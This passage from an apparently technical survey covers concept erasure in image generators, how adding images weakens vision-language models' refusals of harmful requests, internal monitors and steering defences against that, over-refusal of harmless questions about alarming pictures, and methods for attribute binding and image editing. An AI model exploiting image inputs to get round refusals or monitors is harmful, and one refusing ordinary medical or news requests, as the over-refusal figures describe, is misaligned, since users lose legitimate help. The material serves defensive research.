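| CA | 86.4 | 39.5 | 27.7 |
| ESD | 98.3 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| MACE | 96.4 | 62.4 | 58.1 |

ESD removes the target style, but it also removes most similar styles and more than half of the unrelated ones. MACE removes the target style almost as thoroughly and keeps most of what the original model could do. Erasing one style while preserving similar ones is therefore at least partly possible, and the best evidence for this comes from MACE, which doesn't interpret the model's features.

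SAeUron's 98.7% for other styles looks better still, but it is an average over styles as different as Cartoon, Bricks and Byzantine. SAeUron's rule for scoring features could easily fail on closely related styles. Suppose one feature represents post-impressionist brushwork. It accounts for 5% of all activation on Van Gogh pictures, 4.5% on pictures by other post-impressionists, and nothing elsewhere. If one comparison picture in 50 is post-impressionist, the feature's average share on the comparison set is only 0.09%, and its score is 4.91 percentage points. The feature would look almost unique to Van Gogh, but reversing it would damage post-impressionist styles in general. If the comparison pictures came only from other post-impressionists, the score would drop to 0.5 points, and a feature more specific to Van Gogh could rank first. This change would be easy to test, provided that the SAE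 has learned such a feature.

Scoring the result is also difficult. Shi and colleagues used a detector to recognise Seurat's style and found that its results depended on whether "pointillism" was offered as an alternative label. A pointillist landscape that doesn't specifically resemble Seurat's work could then count as a failed erasure, while a model that could no longer produce pointillism at all would get a perfect score for removing his style. In a fair test, people who know the paintings would judge separately whether the model has lost Seurat's style and whether it can still produce pointillism.

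Refusing prompts that name the artist is the most precise option for a company that runs its own service, because users can still request images in the style of the artist's movement. But the model keeps its full ability to imitate the artist, so refusal doesn't help a painter who objects to the weights containing that ability.

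## Keeping vision-language models from complying with harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a VLM built on such a model usually inherits this training. But adding an image to the input may lead the VLM to answer a request it would otherwise have refused.

A model refuses when it declines a request, withholds the content, or offers only a safe alternative. It complies when it provides the substance of what the user asked for, even with a warning. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses roughly these definitions. It also counts a reply to the innocent reading of an ambiguous request as an answer rather than a refusal, so fewer refusals don't always mean more harmful answers.

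Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Many studies detect refusals by searching responses for phrases such as "I cannot". The phrase list supplied with VLGuard, a safety dataset for VLMs, also contains "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can appear in helpful answers, so using it overestimates over-refusal.

### Refusing the caption but not the picture

Xu, Pang and colleagues collected 20,531 pictures of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography for *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), and generated a caption for each. They then asked three VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful answer for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. The figures for LLaVA-1.6 were 51.9% and 2.0%. The VLMs did about as well on captions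 as the language models they were built on, so learning to process images had not destroyed their ability to refuse text.

These numbers measure the difference between text and images better than they measure danger, since describing a photo of a cigarette harms nobody.

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the middle-layer activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to separate safe from unsafe requests. The probes were about 90% accurate when the requests were text, but only about 65% accurate when they included images. Probes trained on text requests and tested on requests with images correctly classified about 95% of the safe requests, but also classified about 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

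The researchers then computed a safety direction *s*, the average activation on safe text minus the average on unsafe text. Replacing a caption with its image tended to move the activation along *s*, towards "safe". This shift had a cosine similarity with *s* above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Images must also have made safe and unsafe requests harder to tell apart, because a probe retrained on images didn't recover its full accuracy, as it would have if images had moved every activation by the same amount.

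Newer models don't all follow this pattern. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. If *H* is the share of harmful requests refused, *F* the share of harmless requests refused, and *z* the inverse of the normal distribution function, then

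$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here *d′* measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of request, and *c* is the threshold for refusing. The white image made the model stricter in ten settings and looser in seven, with no clear change in the other five. Adding the image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1%, and lowered the refusal rate of a version of LLaVA-1.5 on harmful requests from 61.8% to 29.3%. The separation *d′* fell clearly in only eight settings. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as the white image.

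*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten models and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text. Five of the models refused over 90% of directly harmful requests whatever the image, so an image could not have raised their refusal rates much. However, a harmful image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate from 90.7% to 76.9%, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when given any image.

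### Testing whether the shift is a cause

Xu and colleagues located the layers where words such as "sorry" first became the most probable. Blocking attention to a caption's harmful words weakened refusals most at these layers. Adding the caption's average activation to every image position made the models safer, especially at the same layers. However, this also gives the model information about the picture's content in text form. A control with harmless captions would help separate that effect from a general closing of the gap between images and text.

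Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, ran a better-controlled test. They measured the average shift in activations that harmless images cause, then subtracted it when the model processed harmful requests with images. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 63 requests that it always refused as text. It refused 15.9% of them when they came with images, and subtracting the shift at layer 16 raised this to 61.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size did not change the refusal rate. Across five models and three layers in each, subtracting the image shift worked clearly better than subtracting a random vector in 13 of 15 cases.

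This is good evidence that the shift weakens refusal in these models. But the researchers kept only requests that the model refused as text, so their test couldn't show an image making a model refuse more often. Zhang and colleagues found that images had this effect on Qwen3-VL-8B. Adding the image's shift to 100 harmless text requests raised refusals from 44 to 65, and subtracting it from the same requests with an image lowered them from 81 to 64. Adding or subtracting random directions had no clear effect.

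Removing the shift therefore moves a model back towards its behaviour on text alone. This improves safety if images make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, but if they make it more likely to refuse, the main benefit is fewer refusals of harmless requests. The direction also has to be computed separately for each model, since the directions for LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B were nearly perpendicular and neither worked in the other model.

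### Monitors that read the model before it answers

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, use the logit lens to check whether a model is inclined to refuse before it writes anything:

1. Collect words that the model often uses in refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable", and make a vector *r* with a 1 for each of these words and a 0 for every other word.
2. Convert the activation *h* at the last input position of each layer *l* into word scores with the output matrix *W*, and compare them with *r*:

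$$F_l = \cos(W h_l, r).$$

3. Use a few safe and unsafe examples to find the layers where *F* differs most between them.
4. Add up *F* over those layers, and flag the request if the total exceeds a threshold.

On the image benchmark MM-SafetyBench, the AUROC was 99.7% for LLaVA, 99.1% for CogVLM and 91.0% for Qwen-VL. GPT-4V, used as a separate detector, scored 85.4%, 82.8% and 77.1%. GPT-4V is an old model, so the comparison is weak evidence about current classifiers.

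A score of 99.7% is hard to reconcile with the 65% accuracy that Zou and colleagues found for probes on LLaVA-1.5. The choice of test examples may explain the difference. MM-SafetyBench contains prohibited requests, so if the harmless examples come from another dataset, a detector could separate the two by image style. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) warns that studies often report a probe's accuracy without checking whether it relies on the context or only on low-level properties of the image. HiddenDetect is less prone to this problem than a trained probe because its refusal words are fixed, but it needs the same check.

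As with hallucination detectors, a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, about 98% of the flagged requests will be harmless. A monitor can also trigger a milder response than refusal. *The Safety Reminder* (2025), for example, trains a classifier on the final layer's activations to decide when to insert a learned safety prompt.

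Reading a model's inclination to refuse may also work only in some models. Zhang and colleagues tracked a similar refusal signal in five models. In two of them, Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA, the white image changed how often the model refused but not the signal before the answer.

### Correcting the shift

ShiftDC, the method of Zou and colleagues, first has the VLM write a caption for the image. It then compares the activation *x* for the request with the image against the activation for the request with the caption, and removes only the part of the difference that lies along the safety direction:

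$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{image}} - \frac{(x_{\text{image}} - x_{\text{caption}}) \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s.$$

Suppose *s* = (1, 0), the caption gives (−2, 1) and the image gives (1, 4). The corrected activation is (−2, 4), which takes its position on the safety direction from the caption and keeps the visual information in the image's second number. The correction therefore depends on the caption mentioning whatever makes the request harmful.

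The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first three columns show the percentage of requests answered without a refusal phrase. MM-Vet measures ordinary ability, and higher scores are better.

| Defence | MM-SafetyBench, generated pictures | MM-SafetyBench, pictures of text | FigStep | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 69.3 | 62.4 | 30.5 |
| Captioning (ECSO) | 40.3 | 43.0 | 9.7 | 25.4 |
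| Defensive prompt (AdaShield) | 42.6 | 42.6 | 12.4 | 27.2 |
| ShiftDC | 38.0 | 39.7 | 8.5 | 30.4 |

ShiftDC is only slightly safer than captioning or a prompt, and its main advantage is that it preserves ordinary ability. For pictures of text, the results differ greatly between categories. In the eight categories that Zou and colleagues report separately, which include fraud and illegal activity, the rate fell from about 53% to 10%. The overall average implies that it stayed near 88% in the other five. These include requests for legal, financial and health advice, where an answer isn't necessarily harmful.

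The false alarm rate on three sets of harmless questions changed by −0.4 to +1.6 percentage points. The questions were general-purpose, so they were an easy test of over-refusal.

ASTRA, from Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Steering Away from Harm*, targets images that someone has altered to provoke harmful answers. It finds the patches most responsible and averages the difference they make to the activations, which gives a harmful direction *v*. Always subtracting *v* would damage ordinary answers, so ASTRA subtracts it only when the activation *h* points that way relative to a typical activation *h₀*:

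$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h - h_0,\, v)\big)\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

ASTRA reduced harmful answers on the most heavily altered images from 53.6% to 9.1% for MiniGPT-4 and from 76.4% to 15.5% for Qwen2-VL. A safety reminder in the prompt reduced them only to 43.6% and 58.2%. JailGuard, which checks whether answers stay consistent when the input changes, reduced them to 28.2% and 15.5%, matching ASTRA on Qwen2-VL, but it was nine times slower on MiniGPT-4. The test favoured ASTRA because its direction came from images altered to the same degree as the test images. Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA caused little loss of performance on harmless inputs.

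Yin and colleagues compared several directions at equal strength. The table gives averages over their five models and three layers, in percentage points:

| Intervention | Refusals regained | Loss on MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average image shift | 21.9 | 0.1 |
| Subtract the shift specific to attack images | 25.9 | 0.6 |
| Subtract a direction learned from text refusals | 17.1 | 0.1 |
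| Instruction to ignore the image | 26.7 | 1.4 |
| Subtract a random direction | −1.0 | 0.7 |

Yin and colleagues call the second intervention ShiftDC-like, but the original ShiftDC corrects each input along a direction learned from text. The instruction, which requires no access to the model's internals, restored the most refusals on average. It worked well on Qwen2.5-VL but had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5-7B in the test at layer 16. MMBench consists of questions about images, so a loss of only 1.4 points suggests the models mostly kept using the image despite the instruction.

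The measured benefit can depend heavily on how researchers count refusals. In the test against random directions, Yin and colleagues searched for refusal words at the start of each answer and found that subtracting the image's shift regained 41 points on average. When a language model judged the answers instead, the gain was only 8 points. The judge counted 81–95% of the undefended models' answers as refusals, compared with 11–32% for the word search, so those models needed less correction than the word search suggested.

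Steering may still help newer models with requests that become risky only when text and image combine. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B with directions from refused text requests raised their tendency to refuse such combinations, and raised it less for harmless inputs. A blank image makes both models stricter, so they probably fail on these combinations because they don't recognise the risk.

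### Training the model to treat images like text

The remedy proposed by Xu and colleagues, TGA, trains the VLM to give an image activations similar to those of its caption. Lin and colleagues describe this as localized training, but TGA does it at every layer, not just the ones Xu and colleagues located, and the main training stage updates all parameters.

TGA avoided harmful answers 21% of the time, averaged over the seven categories of picture. LLaVA-1.6 did so less than 1% of the time, and the underlying language model did so 34% of the time when given captions. On POPE, which tests object recognition, TGA's accuracy was within 0.3 points of a LLaVA-1.5 built on the same language model. Xu and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. Their results support aligning images with text, but to show that the located layers matter for training, they would need to train only those layers and compare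 the result with training the same number of other layers.

They also did not compare TGA with safety fine-tuning on harmful images, because TGA is meant to work without such examples. For a developer who has the examples, this comparison matters most. As a drawback of fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a white image increased refusals of safe instructions after fine-tuning on VLGuard.

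A separate classifier can check both the request and the answer, and a developer can replace it without changing the VLM. An internal monitor adds less computation because it reuses what the VLM already computes, but the evidence doesn't show that it is more accurate than a current classifier trained for the purpose.

The researchers tested these internal defences on open models. Yin and colleagues note that outsiders can't read the hidden states of the strongest closed models, and Zhang and colleagues make no claim about hosted systems, which may have additional filters. Their results don't show whether any laboratory uses such monitors or steering on images in its products.

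### Harmless questions about alarming pictures

A nurse may ask about a photo of a deep wound, or a journalist may need a description of a war picture. *MOSSBench* (2024) gives an example in which a user asked the Claude and Gemini models of the time to describe a picture of self-harm. Claude refused, while Gemini described the picture and added a crisis line number. Gemini's answer was more useful to someone who needed to know what the picture showed, but a search for refusal phrases could mistake its supportive language for a refusal.

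Nine of the ten models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* refused fewer than 26% of harmless questions paired with harmful images. Without an image, they refused fewer than 7% of harmless questions. When harmful photographs were paired with a neutral template question, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93%, so some models may be far too cautious for medical or news work.

The defences could make this worse. ShiftDC puts a request with an image at the same position on the safety direction as the request with a caption, so if the language model is too cautious about wounds described in words, the VLM will be too cautious about pictures of them. The test used by Xu and colleagues rewards a model for refusing to describe a picture of a knife. A better test would pair the same alarming picture with harmful and harmless questions, and the same question with alarming and ordinary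 pictures. A defence that reacts mainly to the picture would fail on the harmless questions.

The right answer also depends on who runs the service. A hospital's assistant should discuss wounds that a children's app might reasonably decline to describe. *Steering to Say No* (2026) proposes steering with configurable limits. It trains the change in activations to follow the difference between allowed and disallowed images, because otherwise the image contributes only weakly to refusal.

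## Getting objects, attributes and relations right in generated images

An image generator that can draw a red book and a yellow vase separately may still draw a yellow book when prompted with "a red book and a yellow vase". This is a failure of attribute binding, the part of compositionality that involves putting each attribute on the right object.

### Four kinds of mistake and how to score them

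With this prompt, a generator can leave out the vase, swap the two colours or draw two vases. If the prompt also specifies where the vase stands, the generator can get that relation wrong. It can also give an attribute to something that isn't in the prompt. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* (Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), the prompt "a spiky bowl and a green cat" produced a spiky plant.

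Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *T2I-CompBench++*, wrote 8,000 prompts in eight categories and chose a scoring rule for each. For colours, textures and shapes, a model that answers questions about images checks each object separately, and the score is the product of its probabilities of "yes":

$$\text{score} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{a red book?}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{a yellow vase?}).$$

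If both probabilities are 0.9, the score is 0.81. If the vase is red and the second probability drops to 0.1, the score is 0.09. A picture with no vase could also score 0.09, so the score doesn't show which mistake occurred.

An object detector scores relations and counts. One object is "on the left of" another if its centre is further left, the horizontal distance between the centres is greater than the vertical distance, and their bounding boxes hardly overlap. For counts, each kind of object gets half its score for appearing and half for appearing in the right number. A picture of one pear and two knives therefore scores 0.75 for the prompt "one pear and three knives".

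Relations such as "holding" are scored by CLIP similarity, which seems nearly useless for this. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) tested six generators whose colour scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.83, yet all six scored 0.31 or 0.32 on these relations.

*GenEval* (2023) introduced another common detector-based benchmark. On images where all the human annotators agreed, its results matched theirs 91% of the time.

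### Making attention maps follow the grammar

One possible cause of these mistakes is the generator's cross-attention maps. The book may turn yellow if the map for "yellow" covers it, and the vase may never appear if other words take too much of the attention from "vase".

*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) addresses missing objects. During generation, the method finds the noun with the weakest map and adjusts the unfinished image to strengthen it. SynGen, the method of Rassin and colleagues, addresses binding. It uses a grammar parser to match each modifier *m* with its noun *n*, and compares their attention maps *A* with those of the unrelated words *U*:

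$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(m,n)} \Big[ d(A_m, A_n) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(d(A_m, A_u) + d(A_u, A_n)\big) \Big].$$

The distance *d* is zero when two maps are identical. In each of the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, SynGen changes the unfinished image *z* to reduce this loss, z → z − α∇L. This moves the maps for "yellow" and "vase" closer together and away from the maps for "red" and "book".

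People checked the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated, and the table gives the results as percentages. An attribute can count in both of the first two columns if it appears on the right object and on a wrong one.

| Prompts | Method | Attributes on the right object | Attributes on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two simple objects | Unmodified | 59.1 | 68.6 | 20.6 |
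| | Attend-and-Excite | 81.9 | 63.8 | 1.4 |
| | SynGen | 94.8 | 23.8 | 2.8 |
| Several unusual modifiers | Unmodified | 47.8 | 30.4 | 26.2 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 52.5 | 31.6 | 10.8 |
| | SynGen | 74.9 | 19.5 | 16.3 |
| Natural captions | Unmodified | 52.7 | 27.2 | 36.6 |
| | Attend-and-Excite | 56.3 | 26.4 | 33.2 |
| | SynGen | 63.7 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

Attend-and-Excite nearly eliminated missing objects on simple prompts but hardly reduced wrong bindings, while SynGen reduced both. This is good evidence that attention maps affect binding as well as reflect it. The improvement was smaller on natural captions, where about a third of the objects were still missing.

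Rassin and colleagues also tested the two parts of the loss on 100 prompts. Raters preferred the full method for matching the prompt in 27 cases and the version that only pulled related maps together in none, with no winner in 66. Keeping unrelated words apart therefore seems essential. The changes may make images less attractive, since raters in the same test found the unmodified picture the most attractive in 28 cases and SynGen's in 22. SynGen also took 9.8 seconds per image, compared with 8.8 for Attend-and-Excite and 4 for the unmodified model.

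### Correcting the text vectors

The fault may arise earlier, in the text encoder. *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings* (Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found that in "a green bench and a red car", CLIP's last layer adds more information from "green" than from "red" to the vector for "car". In that layer, the second noun drew more from the wrong adjective in 66% of colour prompts, but the average across all layers was 19%. The last-layer figure for the language model Llama 3 8B was 1.5%.

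Mixed vectors can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's text encoder only passes information forwards. In "a red book and a yellow vase", the vector for "book" can't contain "yellow", so mixing could explain a red vase but not a yellow book. Also, when Zarei and colleagues corrected the wrong attention by hand in CLIP's last three layers, the colour score improved by only 2.9%.

*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) reports another possible cause. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 tokens with end-of-text tokens, whose vectors can take in information from all the words. When the researchers removed the colour from these vectors but left it in the word vectors, the model no longer drew black sheep or blue apples when asked to. When a prompt had two objects, the padding vectors mixed information about both, so they could make the book yellow.

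Zarei and colleagues then tested whether Stable Diffusion 1.4 could draw the right combinations with better text vectors. They kept the U-Net fixed and optimised the vectors for each prompt on good pictures of that prompt, which raised the colour score from 0.36 to 0.75. The U-Net can therefore produce many of these combinations. But vectors optimised on pictures may contain visual details that no text encoder could supply, so the result doesn't prove that CLIP causes all of the failures.

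Their practical method, WiCLP, learns one correction for all prompts. It replaces each token's vector *c* with a linear function of that vector and its neighbours within a distance *s*:

$$c_i' = W^{\top}[c_{i-s}, \dots, c_{i+s}] + b.$$

The table shows T2I-CompBench scores before and after the correction, multiplied by 100:

| Generator | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 37.7 → 53.8 | 41.6 → 56.7 | 35.8 → 45.3 |
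| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.7 → 65.0 | 49.2 → 60.4 | 42.2 → 48.2 |
| SD-XL | 57.7 → 78.0 | 52.2 → 65.6 | 46.7 → 51.7 |
| PixArt-α | 38.8 → 52.9 | 45.6 → 55.4 | 40.9 → 43.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 81.6 → 82.1 | 73.0 → 74.9 | 58.5 → 59.6 |

These scores may exaggerate the improvement, because Zarei and colleagues chose the training pictures with the same scoring model they used for the test. People comparing pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 preferred the corrected version 52% of the time and the original 35%. Image quality fell somewhat on Stable Diffusion 2, where FID rose from 23.3 to 27.4. The correction should add very little computation, since it is a single matrix multiplication per token.

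Magnet, the method of Zhuang and colleagues, needs no training. For "vase", it takes the noun's vector in "yellow vase" and subtracts its vector in "vase" alone, which gives a direction *v⁺* towards yellow. It computes *v⁻* from "red vase" in the same way, and changes the noun's vector to

$$\hat{c} = c + \alpha v^{+} - \beta v^{-}, \qquad \alpha = e^{0.6-\omega}, \quad \beta = 1 - \omega^2.$$

Here ω is the similarity between the first and last end-of-text vectors for "yellow vase". ω is low for unusual combinations such as a blue apple, so they get a stronger push. The method averages the directions over five similar nouns to make them more reliable. It doesn't edit the end-of-text vectors, because these mix information about the objects too much to separate it.

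On prompts with two coloured objects, Magnet raised the share of drawn objects with the right colour from 59.1% to 74.0%, compared with 66.2% for Attend-and-Excite. But Attend-and-Excite drew 84.6% of the requested objects and Magnet only 68.6%. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of requested objects that appeared in the right colour, which was about 39% for the unmodified model, 51% for Magnet and 56% for Attend-and-Excite. Magnet's main advantage is speed, as it added 2.9% to the running time while Attend-and-Excite doubled it.

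### Fixes that need no diagnosis

Fine-tuning can improve binding without an explanation of why the model gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues generated many pictures, kept those that best matched their prompts, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on them. In the comparison by Zarei and colleagues, this method scored 64.1 on colour, close to Attend-and-Excite (64.0) and WiCLP (65.0). Looking inside the model therefore gave little advantage in accuracy, though WiCLP trains fewer parameters and reduced image quality less.

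A language model can also plan where each object should go before the generator starts. RealCompo, which combines such layouts with ordinary generation, scored 77.4 on colour, 74.3 on texture and 60.3 on shape. Its texture and shape scores are higher than WiCLP's on every generator except Stable Diffusion 3, where the two methods are about level. GLIGEN, which also places objects in given boxes, scored only 42.9 on colour, so a layout alone isn't enough. These methods don't all use the same generator, so the comparison is rough.

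### Larger generators and stronger text encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 scored 81.6 on colour without any correction, above the 75 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reached with vectors optimised separately for each prompt. WiCLP raised Stable Diffusion 3's score by only half a point, possibly in part because its training pictures for this test came from SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 itself, so it had no better generator to learn from.

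A stronger text encoder doesn't guarantee good binding. PixArt-α uses T5 but does about as badly on colour as Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP. DeepFloyd, which also uses T5, scored 60.4 with its standard first-stage U-Net and 43.6 with a smaller one. Shahabadi and colleagues provide a similar comparison for Infinity, a generator that builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise. Its two sizes use the same text encoder. These are GenEval scores, in per cent:

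| Generator | Both objects present | Colours of two objects | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-XL | 66.4 | 21.0 | 10.5 | 40.9 |
| PixArt-α | 50.5 | 9.3 | 6.8 | 43.8 |
| Flux-Dev | 78.5 | 47.0 | 18.5 | 71.6 |
| Infinity-2B | 79.8 | 59.0 | 27.0 | 59.7 |
| Infinity-8B | 93.7 | 76.5 | 57.8 | 77.8 |

Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, tested how much newer generators need from the text encoder. They replaced each word's vector with its average over unrelated sentences in which the word had the same position. The new vector for "vase" encoded the word and its position, but nothing about other words in the prompt, such as "yellow" or "red".

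With these vectors, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 produced pictures that a VLM judged no worse than the originals at least 65% of the time on most benchmarks. The older U-Net models SD-XL and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored only 4% and 0.2%. These models also differ in training data and size, but in a smaller experiment that gave a transformer and a U-Net the same T5 encoder, the transformer scored 68% and the U-Net 26%.

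Diffusion transformers can therefore often match adjectives to nouns from the words and their order. This makes mixed text vectors less likely to be their main problem and weakens the case for methods such as WiCLP and Magnet. The encoder's context still matters for some prompts. On long, detailed ones, the simplified vectors did as well or better only 42% to 57% of the time.

The strongest generators hardly need these remedies for simple prompts any more. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that the best GenEval score rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 for recent models. Many of the remaining errors may be scoring mistakes by the benchmark. Kamath, Hu and Ghazvininejad (2025) found that GenEval's automatic scores had come to agree less with human judgement as generators improved. *EPIC* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged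 190 of them correct.

### What still goes wrong

GenOlympiad contains 801 much harder prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9% of the prompts that could be scored. It scored 17.1% on quantities and precision, and 11.2% on spatial and 3D reasoning. The open model FLUX.2 dev scored 3.5% overall.

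Some of these failures come from reasoning rather than drawing. GPT-Image-2.5's overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its prompts. The score rose from 6.5% to 55.8% on prompts that require a calculation, presumably because GPT-5.6 Sol could work out the answer first. It fell from 18.4% to 12.5% on spatial prompts. GPT-6 Astra did better than any image generator by writing code that draws the picture, scoring 40.5% overall and 40.8% on quantities, although Hu and colleagues found its pictures less attractive.

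Interpretability research has begun to explain how diffusion transformers handle relations. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight arrangements. The models learned colours first, then shapes, then binding, and relations last.

In a model that received a fixed random vector for each word, plus the word's position, two attention heads were mostly responsible for putting the right shapes in the right places. Starting at the first denoising step, one head attended to words such as "above" and marked where the first object should go on the canvas. The other attended to the shape words later and helped draw the right shape in each place. Removing the first head's attention to relation words lowered accuracy on relations from 67% to 33%, while removing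 other heads had negligible effects.

By contrast, a model trained with T5 read both the relation and the object from a single word's vector, where T5 had already combined them. It was about as accurate on ordinary prompts, but its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers added one filler word. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the text encoder may be the bottleneck for relations in real generators too.

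The results of Spingarn and colleagues make that less likely, since large diffusion transformers often draw the right relation without any context from the encoder. The small models saw only a narrow range of prompts, so they could rely on one word's vector, which might fail on the varied captions used to train large generators. The circuit also can't explain wrong counts, because every training picture contained two objects.

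## Controlling and editing generated images

Control means changing one chosen property of a generated image by a chosen amount while the rest of the image stays the same. For example, a user might like the picture generated from the prompt "a woman standing next to a man in front of their car" but want the man to look a little older.

Prompting is a poor way to control or edit a generated image. Words allow only coarse changes, with no continuous scale from "person" to "old person", and a small change to the prompt often changes the whole picture, even from the same starting noise. Model editing is also unsuitable, because it permanently changes what the generator draws. Users need a setting that applies to a single picture and that they can turn up, down or off.

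Researchers measure three things. For the strength of the change, they usually take the CLIP similarity *s* between the picture and a description *d* of the desired result, such as "an old man", and compare it before and after the edit:

$$\Delta = s(\text{edited}, d) - s(\text{original}, d).$$

Researchers measure preservation with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, and sometimes use a face-recognition model to check that a person's identity is preserved. They measure image quality with FID or by asking people. Neither strength nor preservation means much alone, because an edit that does nothing has a perfect LPIPS of zero and a completely new picture can score well on strength.

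### Reusing the attention maps

In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) edited images made by Google's generator Imagen. Their method relies on the finding that cross-attention maps largely determine a picture's layout. To change one word of the prompt and keep the layout, it generates the original and edited pictures side by side and reuses the original's maps in the edited one.

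Suppose the user wants to turn "a big red bicycle" into "a big red car", generation takes 50 steps, and the user chooses to reuse the maps for the first 20:

1. Both pictures start from the same noise.
2. At the first step, the model computes a map *M* for each word of the bicycle prompt. For the second picture it uses these maps with the values *V\** from the car prompt, so the cross-attention output is *MV\**. Positions that attended to "bicycle" now attend just as strongly to "car" and receive information about a car.
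3. The model repeats this up to step 20. By then the second picture has a red object where the bicycle was, in similar surroundings.
4. From step 21, the second picture uses its own maps, so the car's body can extend beyond the bicycle's outline.

If no maps are reused, the second picture has little in common with the first. Reusing them at every step preserves the layout but constrains the shape too much. In one of Hertz and colleagues' examples, the requested car came out as a bicycle. The user can set the cut-off between these extremes.

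The method can also multiply one word's map by a number between −2 and 2, for example to put more or less snow on "a snowy mountain". This adjusts the word's effect continuously, but it works only for words already in the prompt. The maps are also too coarse for very precise edits, and the method can't move an object. To edit a real photo, the user must first find starting noise that reproduces it, which often distorts the picture.

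Prompt-to-Prompt depends directly on a finding about the model's internals that Hertz and colleagues support only with example images. The method is not easy to apply to diffusion transformers such as Flux, which have no separate cross-attention layers.

### Sliders in the weights

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train a small change to the weights for each property, using LoRA. If *W₀* is one of the model's weight matrices and *ΔW* the trained change, the slider sets

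$$W = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W,$$

where the user chooses the strength α for each picture. To train an age slider, the researchers take the model's noise estimate ε for "person" and shift it by the difference between its estimates for "old person" and "young person":

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon(\text{person}) + \eta\,[\epsilon(\text{old person}) - \epsilon(\text{young person})].$$

They then train *ΔW* so that the model produces this target when the prompt is only "person". The number η sets how far the target moves. Because age can be entangled with other properties, they repeat the bracketed term with different races named in both prompts and add up the results, so that the slider changes age within each race.

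A toy example shows what happens as the strength rises. Suppose a model has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1, and the slider adds 0.2 to each weight:

| Strength α | Weight of each layer | Output for an input of 1 | Part of the output from the α² term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 9.00 | 4.00 |

The weights change in proportion to the strength α, but the output is (1 + 0.2α)² = 1 + 0.4α + 0.04α². The squared term is a tenth of the linear term at strength 1 and equal to it at strength 10. A real generator has many more layers, with nonlinear functions between them, and runs them at every denoising step. High strengths therefore push later layers towards activations unlike those in training, which probably explains much of the distortion. Any side effects of the slider also grow with strength.

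Gandikota and colleagues widen the slider's usable range by leaving it off during the first denoising steps, when the image's layout forms. Some sliders work in only one direction. For example, a glasses slider has nothing to remove from a face without glasses.

On SD-XL, they compared the sliders at a single positive strength with Prompt-to-Prompt:

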